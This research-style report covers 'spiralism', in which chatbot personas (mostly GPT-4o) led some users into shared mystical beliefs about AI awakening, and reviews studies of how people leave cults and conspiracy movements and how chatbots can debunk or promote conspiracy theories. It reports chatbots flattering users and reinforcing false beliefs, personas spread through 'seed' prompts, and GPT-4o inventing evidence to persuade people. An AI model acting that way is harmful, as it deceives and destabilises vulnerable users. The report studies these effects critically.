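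In April, the owner of an ordinary or long-dormant account reports an awakening. In May, the user introduces the chatbot's persona on forums about AI consciousness, and the pair call themselves a "dyad". The human often receives the title "Flamebearer". By June, the pair have a project. Many pairs write "seeds", which are prompts meant to summon a similar persona in another person's chatbot, or "spores", which store a description of one persona so that users can bring it back. Others start forums, publish manifestos or campaign for AI rights. By July, a chatbot writes almost everything that some of the accounts post.

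The vocabulary includes "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice", and some messages consist entirely of emojis and alchemical symbols. Lopez asked several chatbots to translate one of these messages. Some translations shared a few broad themes, such as cycles and the freedom of the mind, but one model produced something quite different and another found no meaning. The symbols worked poorly as a code, though they could still make their users feel like insiders.

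Lopez thought most of the personas were harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but that many cases were fairly benign and psychosis was the exception. The people most often affected seemed to be those who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, were neurodivergent, or were interested in mysticism. These are one observer's impressions, with no comparison group, of people who chose to post in public.

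Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that between 2,000 and tens of thousands of people were involved. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even the top of that range would be a few in every 100,000 users. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* calls the movement "still niche".

Most of the preaching seems to have reached very few outsiders. Users posted the same material on many kinds of forums, and Lopez found that forums for ordinary human discussion shut it down fairly quickly. This often led spiralists to set up their own forums. According to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online*, some people on general AI forums mocked the posts and others complained that they were cult-like. Lopez did not report how many views or votes the posts received, and nobody has counted how many readers became believers.

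Some evidence suggests that the believers formed a movement. They had their own forums, shared terms and techniques, and joined a campaign that helped bring GPT-4o back. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed someone else had written. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, they produced the right sort of persona about half the time.

But people can arrive at the same ideas without influencing one another if they are all talking to the same model. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and suspected a leak or theft. Mindplex cites an Anthropic report that copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, consistently drifted towards discussing consciousness and spiritual themes. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that a seed might carry very little information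 and trigger something the model was already prone to do.

What happened after GPT-4o was retired on 7 August 2025 also suggests that the movement depended on the model. Lopez noticed a distinct cooling-off that month, and many users began returning to their previous interests. If the movement had been held together mainly by its members, losing one product should not have affected it so much. However, GPT-4o was back within days. Lopez also believed that the number of cases was still growing, though more slowly, and nobody has measured either trend.

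Lopez was unsure whether spiralism was a coherent shared ideology or just a set of converging themes. The technology news site dev.ua describes it as quasi-religious, with vague rules, easy entry and no leader. It is probably best described as many parallel private spirals, with some of the users later forming small communities. Most of these users seem to have acquired the belief from a chatbot before they found other believers, the reverse of the order Lofland and Stark saw.

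Lopez's parasite comparison, in which a persona harms its user and gets the user to spread it, is less helpful. One commenter objected that it leaves out what the users believed, since anyone who thought they had found a conscious being in distress might reasonably post strange messages to help it. Lopez replied that users also acted from an inflated sense of importance, and agreed that interviews would be useful. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post by another writer, notes that the parasite language has mostly been descriptive and asks what it would predict. The users' motives seem a better guide to how they might leave, because someone who believes they are protecting a friend needs a different conversation from someone who enjoys being a Flamebearer.

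### Which functions match, and what that implies for exit

| Function | Does a chatbot perform it? | Implication for exit |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Yes, more constantly than most groups | An independent opinion could help in both cases |
| Special status | Yes | Leaving means giving up a flattering identity |
| Mission | Yes, but usually nobody supervises it | The person may need another source of purpose |
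| Authority | Partly | A plain error or another chatbot's answer may be enough to break it |
| Private language | Partly | It matters most where users have formed a community |
| Isolation | Partly | Friends and relatives matter in both cases, and no leader forbids contact with them |
| Company of other believers | Not in a private spiral | The user loses no friends by leaving, but has no fellow doubter to leave with |
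| Surveillance and punishment | No | The user can leave at once, and can also return at once |

Research on leaving groups should be most useful where it concerns outside relationships, shame and the loss of purpose, because people in chatbot spirals face all three. It should be least useful where it concerns escape from other people's control. Groups and chatbots may even call for opposite approaches to a person's belief that they have special status. Meeting other believers usually strengthens a group member's faith, but a chatbot user who thinks they alone were chosen may start to doubt it after meeting twenty other people with the same title.

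Spiralists who have made friends on the forums are more like group members, since they would be leaving people as well as a chatbot. For everyone else, stopping is easy in practical terms, but staying away may be harder, because they only have to open the app to return, while a former group member has to face the people they left.

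## Why people leave groups and what leaving involves

People can stop believing in a group and leave it at quite different times. *Exit Stories* (Phadke, 2025), a study of how people on Reddit describe leaving groups, mentions that some members of religious groups use the term "PIMO" (physically in, mentally out) for those who have stopped believing but still attend. *Being in-between* (Hadding, Semb and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite state, based on interviews with 11 former members of Swedish cults who had left physically but not psychologically. One had been afraid of being killed on the spot for saying anything slightly negative about the group. A relative who sees only a person's conduct could mistake someone who has secretly stopped believing for a loyal member, or assume that someone who has left but is still afraid is free of the group.

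Some people leave a group without deciding to. Peace Science Digest, in a summary of research on terrorism, classifies exits as individual or collective, and as voluntary or involuntary. Facebook's removal of QAnon groups forced a collective, involuntary exit, at least from those groups. Expulsion is an individual, involuntary exit. For *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people who had left strict religious groups in Finland, including four who had been expelled. The paper reports that people who leave involuntarily may not begin to doubt until afterwards.

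### Ebaugh's stages of role exit

Sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh's *Becoming an Ex* (1988) treats leaving a group as one example of giving up an important role. Ebaugh, a former Catholic nun, interviewed 185 people who had left roles such as nun, doctor, police officer, spouse or prisoner. She found four common stages in leaving a role, which also appear in accounts of leaving religious groups and conspiracy movements.

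1. **First doubts.** The person becomes disillusioned with the role. One Reddit user began to doubt a church's doctrine after noticing that members of its governing body explained the commandments differently.
2. **Seeking alternatives.** The person starts to consider other ways of living. Another user had learned that everyone who left the faith was doomed, but some cousins who had left seemed really happy.
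3. **The turning point.** Something triggers a final decision. A flat-earther whom Matthias and colleagues interviewed reached this point when the community asked for help that drew on the interviewee's professional expertise. It "was crossing a line of ethics", and the interviewee took the claims apart instead.
4. **Creating the ex-role.** The person builds an identity that includes having left. Buxant and Saroglou (2007), in *Joining and leaving a new religious movement*, asked 20 former members in Belgium how they would begin a book about their lives. Seven referred to their time in the group, and one chose the title *Time lost, time stolen*. Five of those seven had been in the group since childhood.

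The stages are a useful description, but they don't predict who will leave. Ebaugh concentrated on people who had left voluntarily, so someone who had doubts, looked at the alternatives and decided to stay would not be in her sample. The order can also vary. Jitarth Jadeja seems to have reached his turning point before looking for any alternative to QAnon. CNN reported that after watching the video about "tip top", he had no idea what to do next.

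### Push and pull factors

Researchers who study violent extremism sort reasons for leaving into two kinds. Push factors are bad experiences that drive a person out, such as a leader's hypocrisy or quarrels with other members. Pull factors are attractions outside the group, such as a new child or a job. *Why They Leave*, an analysis of 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had left terrorist groups, found that these former members cited push factors more often than pull factors as playing a large role. According to Peace Science Digest, the study is unusual in having a comparison group of people who had been forced out.

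Autobiographies may still exaggerate the difference. A former terrorist has more reason to tell readers that the group was corrupt than that a steady wage looked attractive. The two kinds of factor are also hard to separate. Someone who falls in love with an outsider may start to resent the group's rule against seeing outsiders, even if the rule had never bothered them before.

Push and pull factors also don't explain why many unhappy members stay. Some terrorism researchers have therefore used psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model, which she developed to explain why people stay in relationships. In this model, commitment grows with how satisfied people are and how much they have invested, and shrinks as their alternatives improve. A miserable member with fifteen years in the group and no friends outside it may stay, while a fairly contented recruit with a good job offer may leave.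 The model would also explain why most of the Unification Church recruits whom Eileen Barker followed left early.

### Reasons for leaving in 15,000 Reddit stories

Phadke collected about 106,000 stories from 131 Reddit forums for people who had left something, such as r/exmormon and r/IncelExit, and from question threads elsewhere on the site. Nine in ten of the stories were about religion. Phadke analysed a random 5,000 of these and all the others, about 15,000 in total.

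Phadke listed possible reasons for leaving based on earlier theories of exit, then revised the list while reading samples of the stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o model labelled each story with all the reasons that applied from the final list of 12.

| What people left | Stories analysed | Reasons authors often gave |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 851 | Contradictory information or doubts, nearly 53%; poor mental health and negative self-image, over 40%; personal or world events, over 30%; moral conflict, nearly 30%; control, over 20% |
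| The manosphere (online communities built around ideas about masculinity, often hostile to feminism) | 1,966 | Negative self-image, 63%; poor mental health, 58%; moral conflict, nearly 30%; disappointment with influencers, 26% |
| Religions | 5,000 | Strict or coercive control, among the most common; moral conflict, 36%; conflict with the person's own identity, nearly 30% |
| Political positions | 765 | Contradictory information or doubts, 48%; moral conflict, 36%; the party's bad image, 28% |
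| Lifestyles, mostly vegan and carnivore diets | 6,205 | Poor physical health, 60% |

Contradictory information was the most common reason for giving up a conspiracy theory, but the 53% figure includes people who became less sure as well as people whom evidence persuaded. Phadke had started with separate categories for doubts and for exposure to opposing information, and merged them because they so often appeared together. Some of those persuaded by evidence had found it themselves, while others got it from someone close to them. One believer in Pizzagate (a theory about child abuse by leading Democrats) was shocked at how easily a new girlfriend debunked it.

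The other reasons were often about how believing had affected the person. One user spent about a month reading "disgusting allegations" in a Facebook group, felt that it had "sucked the life out of me", and hid the group to get a break. Some were ashamed of how they had begun to behave, and others could no longer stand the bloodlust towards people the movement disliked. About 60% of the conspiracy stories gave more than one reason, and the reasons probably affected one another. For example, someone who stops reading because they are exhausted also stops seeing the community's answers to objections. The labels record which reasons appeared together but not which came first.

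Phadke concludes that researchers have concentrated too much on correcting false information, citing a survey in which 72.3% of studies of online conspiracy theories focused on misinformation and similar concepts. The stories support this criticism, but they give no reason to neglect evidence, which more people mentioned than anything else.

The system's labels were fairly accurate. Phadke compared them with one person's labels for 250 stories that had not been used to tune the system. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, mental health scored 0.89, moral conflict 0.85 and contradictory information 0.78. "Better external options", the clearest pull factor on the list, scored only 0.63, so the study is weakest at measuring how much people's alternatives mattered.

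Only 414 people wrote the 851 stories about conspiracy theories, so that sample is also smaller than it looks. The three exit forums on the subject contained 506 posts and answers, so at least 345 of the stories came from question threads elsewhere. Phadke notes that answers in such threads are shorter and that people feel they should explain a turning point. Anyone who answers "what made you leave?" has to name something, even if they mostly lost interest.

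Some of these exits did not last. Former followers of the "red pill", a manosphere ideology, said later events sent them back to their old ways of thinking, and some former conspiracy believers also went back to theirs when world events made them feel uncertain.

### How former conspiracy believers describe getting out

The 15 former believers studied in *Learning from the Ex-Believers* also described both intellectual and social reasons for leaving. Engel and Phadke report that some became disillusioned when they noticed inconsistencies in the theories, and others because of the toxic and antisocial attitudes they met online. Spending less time on the internet helped some of them too.

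Whether evidence had any effect depended partly on its source. The flat-earther with professional expertise told Matthias and colleagues that watching a debunking video had been out of the question, "because they're all liars." But the interviewee could check claims about their own profession without trusting an outsider. Another interviewee gave up arguments one at a time until too few were left to sustain the belief. This began with a long conversation with a man who asked people to name the one thing that most convinced them that 9/11 was an inside job.

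Matthias and colleagues infer from interviews with four people who left these communities that every member has a little doubt, which outsiders need only reveal. We can't tell from these interviews whether the people who stayed have any doubt.

### Why people leave high-control groups

In a 1983 study, the sociologist Stuart Wright examined why 45 people had left religious groups, 15 each from the Unification Church, Hare Krishna and the Children of God. He identified four triggers. Some members' isolation from the outside world had broken down, and some had formed a close relationship that competed with their commitment to the group. Lofland and Stark had observed the opposite in people who were joining, who had weak outside ties and intensive contact with members. Other members left because the group had failed to achieve what it promised, or because its leaders did not live by its ideals.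 All of these triggers except leaders' hypocrisy could also affect someone in a delusional spiral.

Another sociologist, Janet Jacobs, studied 40 former members of various groups in 1987. Their ties to other members usually broke first, and their attachment to the leader weakened later. This order suggests that someone can be tired of a group and still devoted to its leader. Many had felt that the leader rejected or humiliated them, or that the leader's affection was false.

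Buxant and Saroglou heard similar reasons from the 20 former members in their study. Five had been deeply shocked when a parent or a senior member broke the group's rules, for example on marital fidelity. Others gradually came to disagree with the doctrine but kept meeting members while they reduced their involvement. The group's demands also became harder to bear as people's interest faded.

None of these 20 people had gone through deprogramming or counselling. Psychologists who surveyed former cult members for a 2009 article likewise found that most had left on their own, some after a period of reflection. They left mainly because they had noticed manipulation, deceit and contradictions between the group's teachings and its actions. Abuse and restrictions on daily life were the next most important reasons.

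However, most former members may have left unaided even if many current members would need help to leave.

### How far to trust exit stories

Some sociologists have distrusted former members' accounts for a different reason, arguing that deprogrammers and anti-cult associations had taught people to describe their experience as abuse. David Bromley and Anson Shupe called these accounts "atrocity tales" in the early 1980s. Deprogramming cannot explain most of the complaints in the 2009 survey, since most of the people in it had left on their own. Contact with associations might explain some of them, because people who join one after leaving hear many other members' stories and may come to tell their own the same way.

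A more serious problem is that most of these studies have no comparison group of people who stayed. If half of the people who left a group had caught its leader lying, but so had half of those who stayed, the lies would not explain who left. Members who stay often know about the things that former members give as their reasons for leaving. Charles Laughead, for example, knew that the flood had not come, but said he could not afford to doubt.

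Buxant and Saroglou compared former members of religious movements with 113 current members. The former members remembered less secure childhood relationships with their mothers. Buxant and Saroglou suspect that such people find it hard to stay attached to anything for long, including a group. However, only 16 former members returned the questionnaire, and many of them came from different movements than the current members. Leaving a group that their parents chose could also change how people remember their parents.

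To find out which experiences lead people to leave, researchers would have to question current members and then see who left. Few groups would agree to this. Exit stories are a good source for the range of reasons people have and for how leaving felt. But their percentages describe what former members chose to tell a particular audience, so 53% is not an estimate of the share of believers whom contradictory information could persuade.

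### Life after leaving

Hadding and colleagues call the period after leaving the "in-between time". The 11 people they interviewed had lost the worldview that explained their lives and did not yet have another. They had spent an average of 16 years in their groups, and seven had grown up in one. Some still wondered whether everyone outside really was evil. They were lonely, and they found it hard to explain their past to people who had never lived that way. One told new acquaintances that they had been at boarding school. Another missed the friends and the feeling of belonging enough to want to go back.

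Björkmark and colleagues heard similar accounts in Finland. One participant felt like an immigrant who had to learn a new way of living, and another was asking "what am I, who am I" at 50. Participants could stop attending quickly, but separating mentally took years, and one woman who had left 35 years earlier said it was still going on.

Former members often grieved for people who were still alive. Some groups forbid members to have contact with anyone who leaves, so a person can lose their whole family and every friend at once. One participant in Björkmark and colleagues' study had been very close to their mother and felt the loss most on Mother's Day. In Buxant and Saroglou's Belgian study, 14 of the 20 former members had broken with friends or family, and four had left a partner who wanted to stay in the group.

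**Shame** took several forms. People who had joined as adults blamed themselves for joining, for the years they had wasted and for what their children had gone through. Those who had grown up in a group often still felt like sinners, and some suspected that any illness or bad luck was God's punishment for leaving.

**Suicide risk** appears in both Nordic studies. Hadding and colleagues' interviewees described suicide attempts, self-harm and heavy drinking during the in-between time, and some of Björkmark and colleagues' participants had thought about suicide. Neither study can show how common this is. Hadding and colleagues recruited through social media, where people who need support may be easier to find. Björkmark and colleagues deliberately looked for people who had found leaving difficult, mostly through an organisation for victims of religion. Several participants in both studies had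 also suffered violence or sexual abuse as members, which could have caused lasting distress whether or not they left.

Buxant and Saroglou advertised more widely, though partly on websites for victims of cults, and got less alarming results. On average, their former members' current well-being did not differ significantly from that of current members or other Belgian adults, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. Four of the 20 former members seemed depressed, and three of those had a history of depression. Still, one former member had needed a year and a half to feel at ease in a singing class because it reminded them of the group's compulsory meetings.

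Many people were also glad to have left. One of the Finnish participants compared it to being cut loose from a ball and chain, and others said it was among the best decisions of their lives. People did not always give up their beliefs when they left. The former members in Buxant and Saroglou's study considered God and spirituality as important as they had when they belonged, but most no longer wanted to share their faith with a group.

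People who leave conspiracy movements rarely have to learn a new way of life, but they can feel a similar shock. Jadeja told RNZ, in *'I was quite embarrassed'*, that "the whole universe sort of collapsed inside of me". Two people interviewed by Matthias and colleagues cut off all contact at once, one by deleting the group from a tablet and the other on the advice of people who knew how the community treated its critics. One of the two had seen other flat-earthers leave and then return, for money or because they were lonely. Engel and Phadke found that online recovery communities helped former believers because other members had been through the same thing and sympathised.

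Friends and relatives outside the group also made a large difference. Björkmark and colleagues found that people who had joined as adults had often kept some of these ties and relied on them heavily after leaving. People who had grown up in a group could lose everyone they knew when they left.

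## What relatives, counsellors and counter-evidence can do

A member of a group may still have relatives who phone, a friend with a spare room or someone patient enough to argue. Any of these could be a protective factor, meaning something that makes entry less likely, involvement shorter or exit easier. Researchers have tested some of these factors in experiments with thousands of people, but know of others only from former members' recollections.

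### Someone outside the group

Rousselet and colleagues (2017), in *Cult membership*, interviewed 31 former cult members about what had drawn them in, kept them there and helped them leave. They concluded that intervention by someone outside the group was an important protective factor. They had expected cult membership to resemble addiction, and found several parallels, including initial relief, staying despite the damage and the importance of family support in leaving. They recommend that families keep in touch with members. They also want social and therapeutic support for people who leave, so that poverty and insecurity don't keep anyone in.

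As in most exit research, nobody in this study had stayed, and current members may have equally devoted relatives.

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, gives similar advice in its guidance on leaving extreme groups. People find it humiliating to admit that they were wrong about major decisions in their lives, and some stay in a group despite serious doubts. A relative can make leaving easier by offering a temporary home, treating the idealism that led the person to join as worth keeping, and suggesting a less harmful cause that it could serve. CREST warns against defining people by their stated beliefs or challenging those beliefs head-on, because they may feel pushed to defend them and become more committed. This is plausible, but CREST describes no test of it.

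Jitarth Jadeja's experience shows why humiliation matters. In a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, republished by RNZ, he said the kind replies to his confession on Reddit gave him "permission to retain some semblance of self-worth and dignity". He had already stopped believing in Q by then, so the replies helped him recover but didn't change his beliefs.

Tanya, a 42-year-old in Auckland, took up vaccine conspiracy theories and ideas related to QAnon during a lockdown, and posted about them on Facebook. While she still believed them, a friend with a background in science messaged her, and over several video calls explained how she herself finds reliable sources and separates fact from fiction in her research. Tanya came to think that fear had driven her own searches more than logic. She gives most of the credit to her friend's compassion, but the friend also taught her a method, and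 we can't tell from one case whether either would have worked alone.

### From deprogramming to exit counselling

According to CREST, the deprogrammers some parents hired in the 1970s relied on force and intimidation. They risked prosecution and lawsuits, and a failed attempt could confirm the group's teaching that outsiders were hostile.

Many practitioners turned instead to exit counselling, in which the member agrees to talk and is free to leave. Methods vary, but an intervention usually goes roughly like this:

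1. **The counsellor talks to the family.** They discuss the member, the group and what has happened so far, partly to judge whether the group is really the problem.
2. **The family prepares.** Relatives learn about the group, stop arguing about its doctrine and try to restore ordinary contact.
3. **The member meets the counsellor.** The family explains who the counsellor is and asks the member to listen. Over a few days the counsellor, often with a former member, presents information about the group and about how groups influence people, and invites the member to assess it.
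4. **The counsellor follows up.** Someone who decides to leave may need housing, work, therapy and contact with other former members.

Steven Hassan, an American counsellor who specialises in helping people leave destructive cults, gives relatives similar advice in the ABC's report. He tells them to find out what persuaded the person, and to keep the conversation respectful enough for the person to reach their own answers. He thinks insults and a barrage of facts do not work. He also thinks that people who have left are less likely to go back if they spend time with others who never shared the belief.

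The evidence for exit counselling comes mainly from the accounts of counsellors and their clients, not from controlled trials, so it is unclear how many clients would have left anyway. Many members leave without counselling, and someone who agrees to spend several days with a counsellor may already have doubts. Researchers could test counselling fairly by offering it to some families at once and to others, chosen at random, a few months later, but few families would want to wait.

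Finding a suitable counsellor can also be difficult. Leila Hay, who left QAnon at about 19, told her first counsellor about her "toxic relationship" with it, but the counsellor had never heard of QAnon.

### What relatives of QAnon believers have tried

Most relatives have to manage without a counsellor. Lauren Mastroni and Robyn Mooney interviewed 15 people from r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum for people close to believers. According to *QAnon casualties* (Dolan, 2024), some had tried deep conversations or gentle debunking, while others limited what they would discuss or avoided the subject altogether. Arguments were frequent and often fruitless because believers rejected anything that contradicted them. One participant compared QAnon to drug addiction and said that "until they recognize they need help you can't do a damn thing." Avoiding the subject brought some families peace for a while,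 but other relationships deteriorated or ended.

That may be too pessimistic. People mostly visit such a forum because someone close to them still believes. A woman whose brother gave up QAnon after one good talk has little reason to join, so these interviews can't show how often talking works.

Relatives may also find it hard to stay as patient as recommended. Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales (2026) analysed 12,747 posts from the same forum in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole*. Writers who saw the belief as a deliberate ideological choice tended to express anger and disgust, while those who described a personal and mental collapse tended to express fear and sadness. An angry relative is probably less likely to offer the believer a way out that avoids humiliation, even though the believer may need one just as much.

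Some volunteers practise these conversations. Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities*, interviewed eight people who respond to misinformation, including one from a European community for relatives of conspiracy believers. That person joins weekly calls where one volunteer plays someone with a strong belief, another asks questions to understand it, and the rest then suggest better questions. The interviewee also makes videos on the subject, but had never heard from anyone that the videos had helped them talk to a relative.

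Success stories were rare in this community. The interviewee recalled one about a young man whose mother had hidden his vaccination papers. A few months later, he had been vaccinated, had moved out and felt much better. Support from other relatives may have helped him, but nothing in the story suggests that his mother changed her mind.

### Can evidence change a believer's mind?

Relatives who decide that facts are useless could cite a disputed review of 75 studies, in which the psychologists Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

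Part of the disagreement comes from how the review measured success. In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), Chan and Albarracín explain that they combined the effect of each correction with the false claim's remaining influence, which they counted as negative. A score of zero therefore means that the correction removed as much of the claim's influence as it left. The average score was close to zero, so corrections often reduced false beliefs but left much of their influence in place.

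Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know many details that a sceptic can't answer, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons, so the researchers tested one in two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

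Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They rated their belief in a summary of the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who rated it above 50. The researchers gave a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each person's reasons and instructed it to argue them out of the theory. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same chatbot about something unrelated, and everyone then rated their belief again.

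Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. In the first experiment, the fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of participants rated their belief below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% still leaned towards the theory or were undecided. Average belief had not recovered when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

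These detailed figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In June 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reported that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. The basic finding still looks sound. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026 that reduced the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044, but the average fall of about 20% and its persistence for two months both stand. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

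### Why the conversations work

The facts seem to matter more than who presents them. In the experiment in *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted in most of them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested similar conversations in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* and also attribute the effect mainly to factual content. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, reports that the fall in belief lasted and that participants came to view Jews more favourably.

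Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had a chatbot discuss the 2020 American election with Republicans who believed that fraud had affected it. One version tailored its information to each person's claim, and another also appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than simply telling people they were wrong, but adding the appeal to values made no significant difference.

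Another experiment, with 955 people, tested whether the conversations work only because people trust a machine to be impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes the design, and Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the effect did not depend on whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. A well-informed friend might therefore achieve something similar, although the arguments here still came from an AI, which can recall details about almost any theory and doesn't lose its temper. Few friends could do the same, but they can offer things a chatbot can't, such as a place to stay.

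### Do the conversations reach committed believers?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a smaller effect on people who considered the theory extremely important to how they saw the world. In the original analysis, these people's belief fell 5.8 points more than the control group's, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 11 points. Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, found that the people who most strongly denied the election result changed most.

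These results are compatible, because someone can be certain of a theory without building a life around it. Scores that start near the top of a scale can also drop further. For someone in a conspiracy movement, the theory's importance to them is probably a better guide than their certainty, and it suggests a weaker effect.

The participants had also agreed to take part in a survey. The flat-earther who told Matthias and colleagues that debunking videos were out of the question would probably have refused the conversation. The chatbot worked better on people who trusted AI and institutions, and members of a conspiracy movement are less likely to trust institutions, at least. The researchers did not test whether anyone left a group. Costello told Axios, in *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), that it's "not a miracle cure".

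Evidence may be most useful early on. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, researchers ran an experiment with 789 American adults. Some Democrats thought the attack was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that a five-turn conversation with a chatbot lowered these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something irrelevant. Uko (2026) points out in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that a theory this new has not had time to become entrenched. Its believers have also had little time to gain or lose friends over it.

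### The same models can argue for a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues later studied people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory and found that a chatbot could raise or lower their belief by about the same amount. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was almost as persuasive. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative.

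One participant was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence in a conversation, the participant was 99% sure. The researchers then disclosed the deception and had GPT-4o rebut the false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

This was an extreme case, but corrections worked on average too. In the first experiment, belief ended 5.8 points lower than it started. But the correction came straight after the deception, and participants learned that the chatbot had misled them. Someone who has spent three weeks on a theory has had far longer to become attached to it, and nobody tells them in advance which chatbot is wrong.

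Large changes in belief, of at least 40 points, were also more common among people who heard the case against the theory (16%) than among those who heard the case for it (7%). Telling the model to use only accurate information reduced its effect on belief by about two-thirds when it promoted a theory, but left the effect roughly unchanged when it debunked one. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

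A chatbot can therefore feed a belief spiral or help someone test the belief against reality. ChatGPT's replies built up Allan Brooks's theory, and Gemini's reply to a neutral question helped end his belief in it. But the debunking chatbots had instructions to argue against the belief. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, and its reply depends on its design, the question and the rest of the conversation.

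Repeating a claim to a chatbot can make its answers a less reliable test of that claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user kept repeating a false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. If each reply were independent, someone who asked the model with the highest rate ten times would have about a 73% chance of seeing it affirm the claim at least once. A person who badly wants the belief to be true might remember only that reply.

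*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more if its style was more conversational, even when it was wrong, and that being able to verify its answers may make them more sceptical. Someone who uses a chatbot to check a belief should therefore ask neutrally, in a conversation without the earlier messages, and then look up the evidence the chatbot gives.

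### Does removing access lead people out?

Platforms can also remove the place where believers meet. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when Reddit acted against three manosphere forums. Reddit "quarantined" all three, hiding them from search and recommendations and making users click past a warning. It later banned two, r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW in 2021.

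The researchers looked for changes in r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave such movements, over the 120 days after each action. They estimated what would have happened otherwise from the forum's earlier activity and that of 48 forums with similar users. Quarantines had no reliable effect. After the bans, activity in r/exredpill was 88% and 65% higher than expected, and more new people posted there.

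Very few people moved from the banned forums to r/exredpill, a recovery forum. Russo and colleagues attribute 46 extra arrivals to the ban on r/Braincels, which had about 50,000 users in their data, and 21 to the ban on r/MGTOW, which had about 123,000. They argue that these counts are minimums because they exclude people who only read r/exredpill, changed their usernames or left the movement without joining a recovery forum. But a ban may also push some people to less regulated sites with more extreme views.

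The newcomers did not seem to have come to cause trouble. Two of the researchers read 200 comments by people who had arrived after Reddit's actions, and 94% of the comments neither supported the manosphere nor attacked the forum. But people can post in a recovery forum without giving up their beliefs, and the study did not follow them long enough to see whether they went back.

This is reasonable evidence that a ban can prompt a few people to seek help, perhaps because it breaks their ties with other members. Most people in a private chatbot spiral have no such ties, so we can infer little from a forum ban about what would happen if they lost access to a chatbot.

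### Ranking the protective factors

The table ranks these factors by how good the evidence for them is, starting with the best.

| Protective factor | Best evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed counter-evidence in a conversation | Randomised experiments with thousands of people, including independent replications | Whether it reaches committed members or leads anyone to leave |
| A ban on the group's forum | Changes after two bans, compared with similar forums | Whether beliefs changed, and how many people moved to more extreme sites |
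| A relationship outside the group | Several interview studies of former members, which broadly agree | Whether people who stayed had less support |
| A way out without humiliation | Expert guidance and individual accounts | Whether it makes people leave or only makes leaving less painful |
| Persuasion by relatives | Interviews with 15 relatives and friends, who had mixed results | How often it works in families who never join a support forum |
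| Exit counselling | Accounts by counsellors and clients | How many clients would have left anyway |

Researchers can randomly assign people to an eight-minute conversation but not to a loyal sister or a friend with a spare room, so the evidence for relationships is weaker. Relationships may still help more, and they may also determine whether someone considers evidence at all. Tanya listened to her friend, and the Pizzagate believer in Phadke's collection listened to a new girlfriend, but both might have ignored a stranger with the same facts.

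## How chatbot spirals end

The evidence on how people leave delusional spirals consists of case reports, interviews, news stories and the records of one support group. News stories favour the worst cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed this coverage in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, and they explain in Stuff (2026) that the 71 articles they found, about 36 cases, concentrated on suicide and hospital stays. People who spent a week on a grand theory, lost interest and went back to work are probably missing from the coverage because their stories aren't newsworthy.

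### How many people recover?

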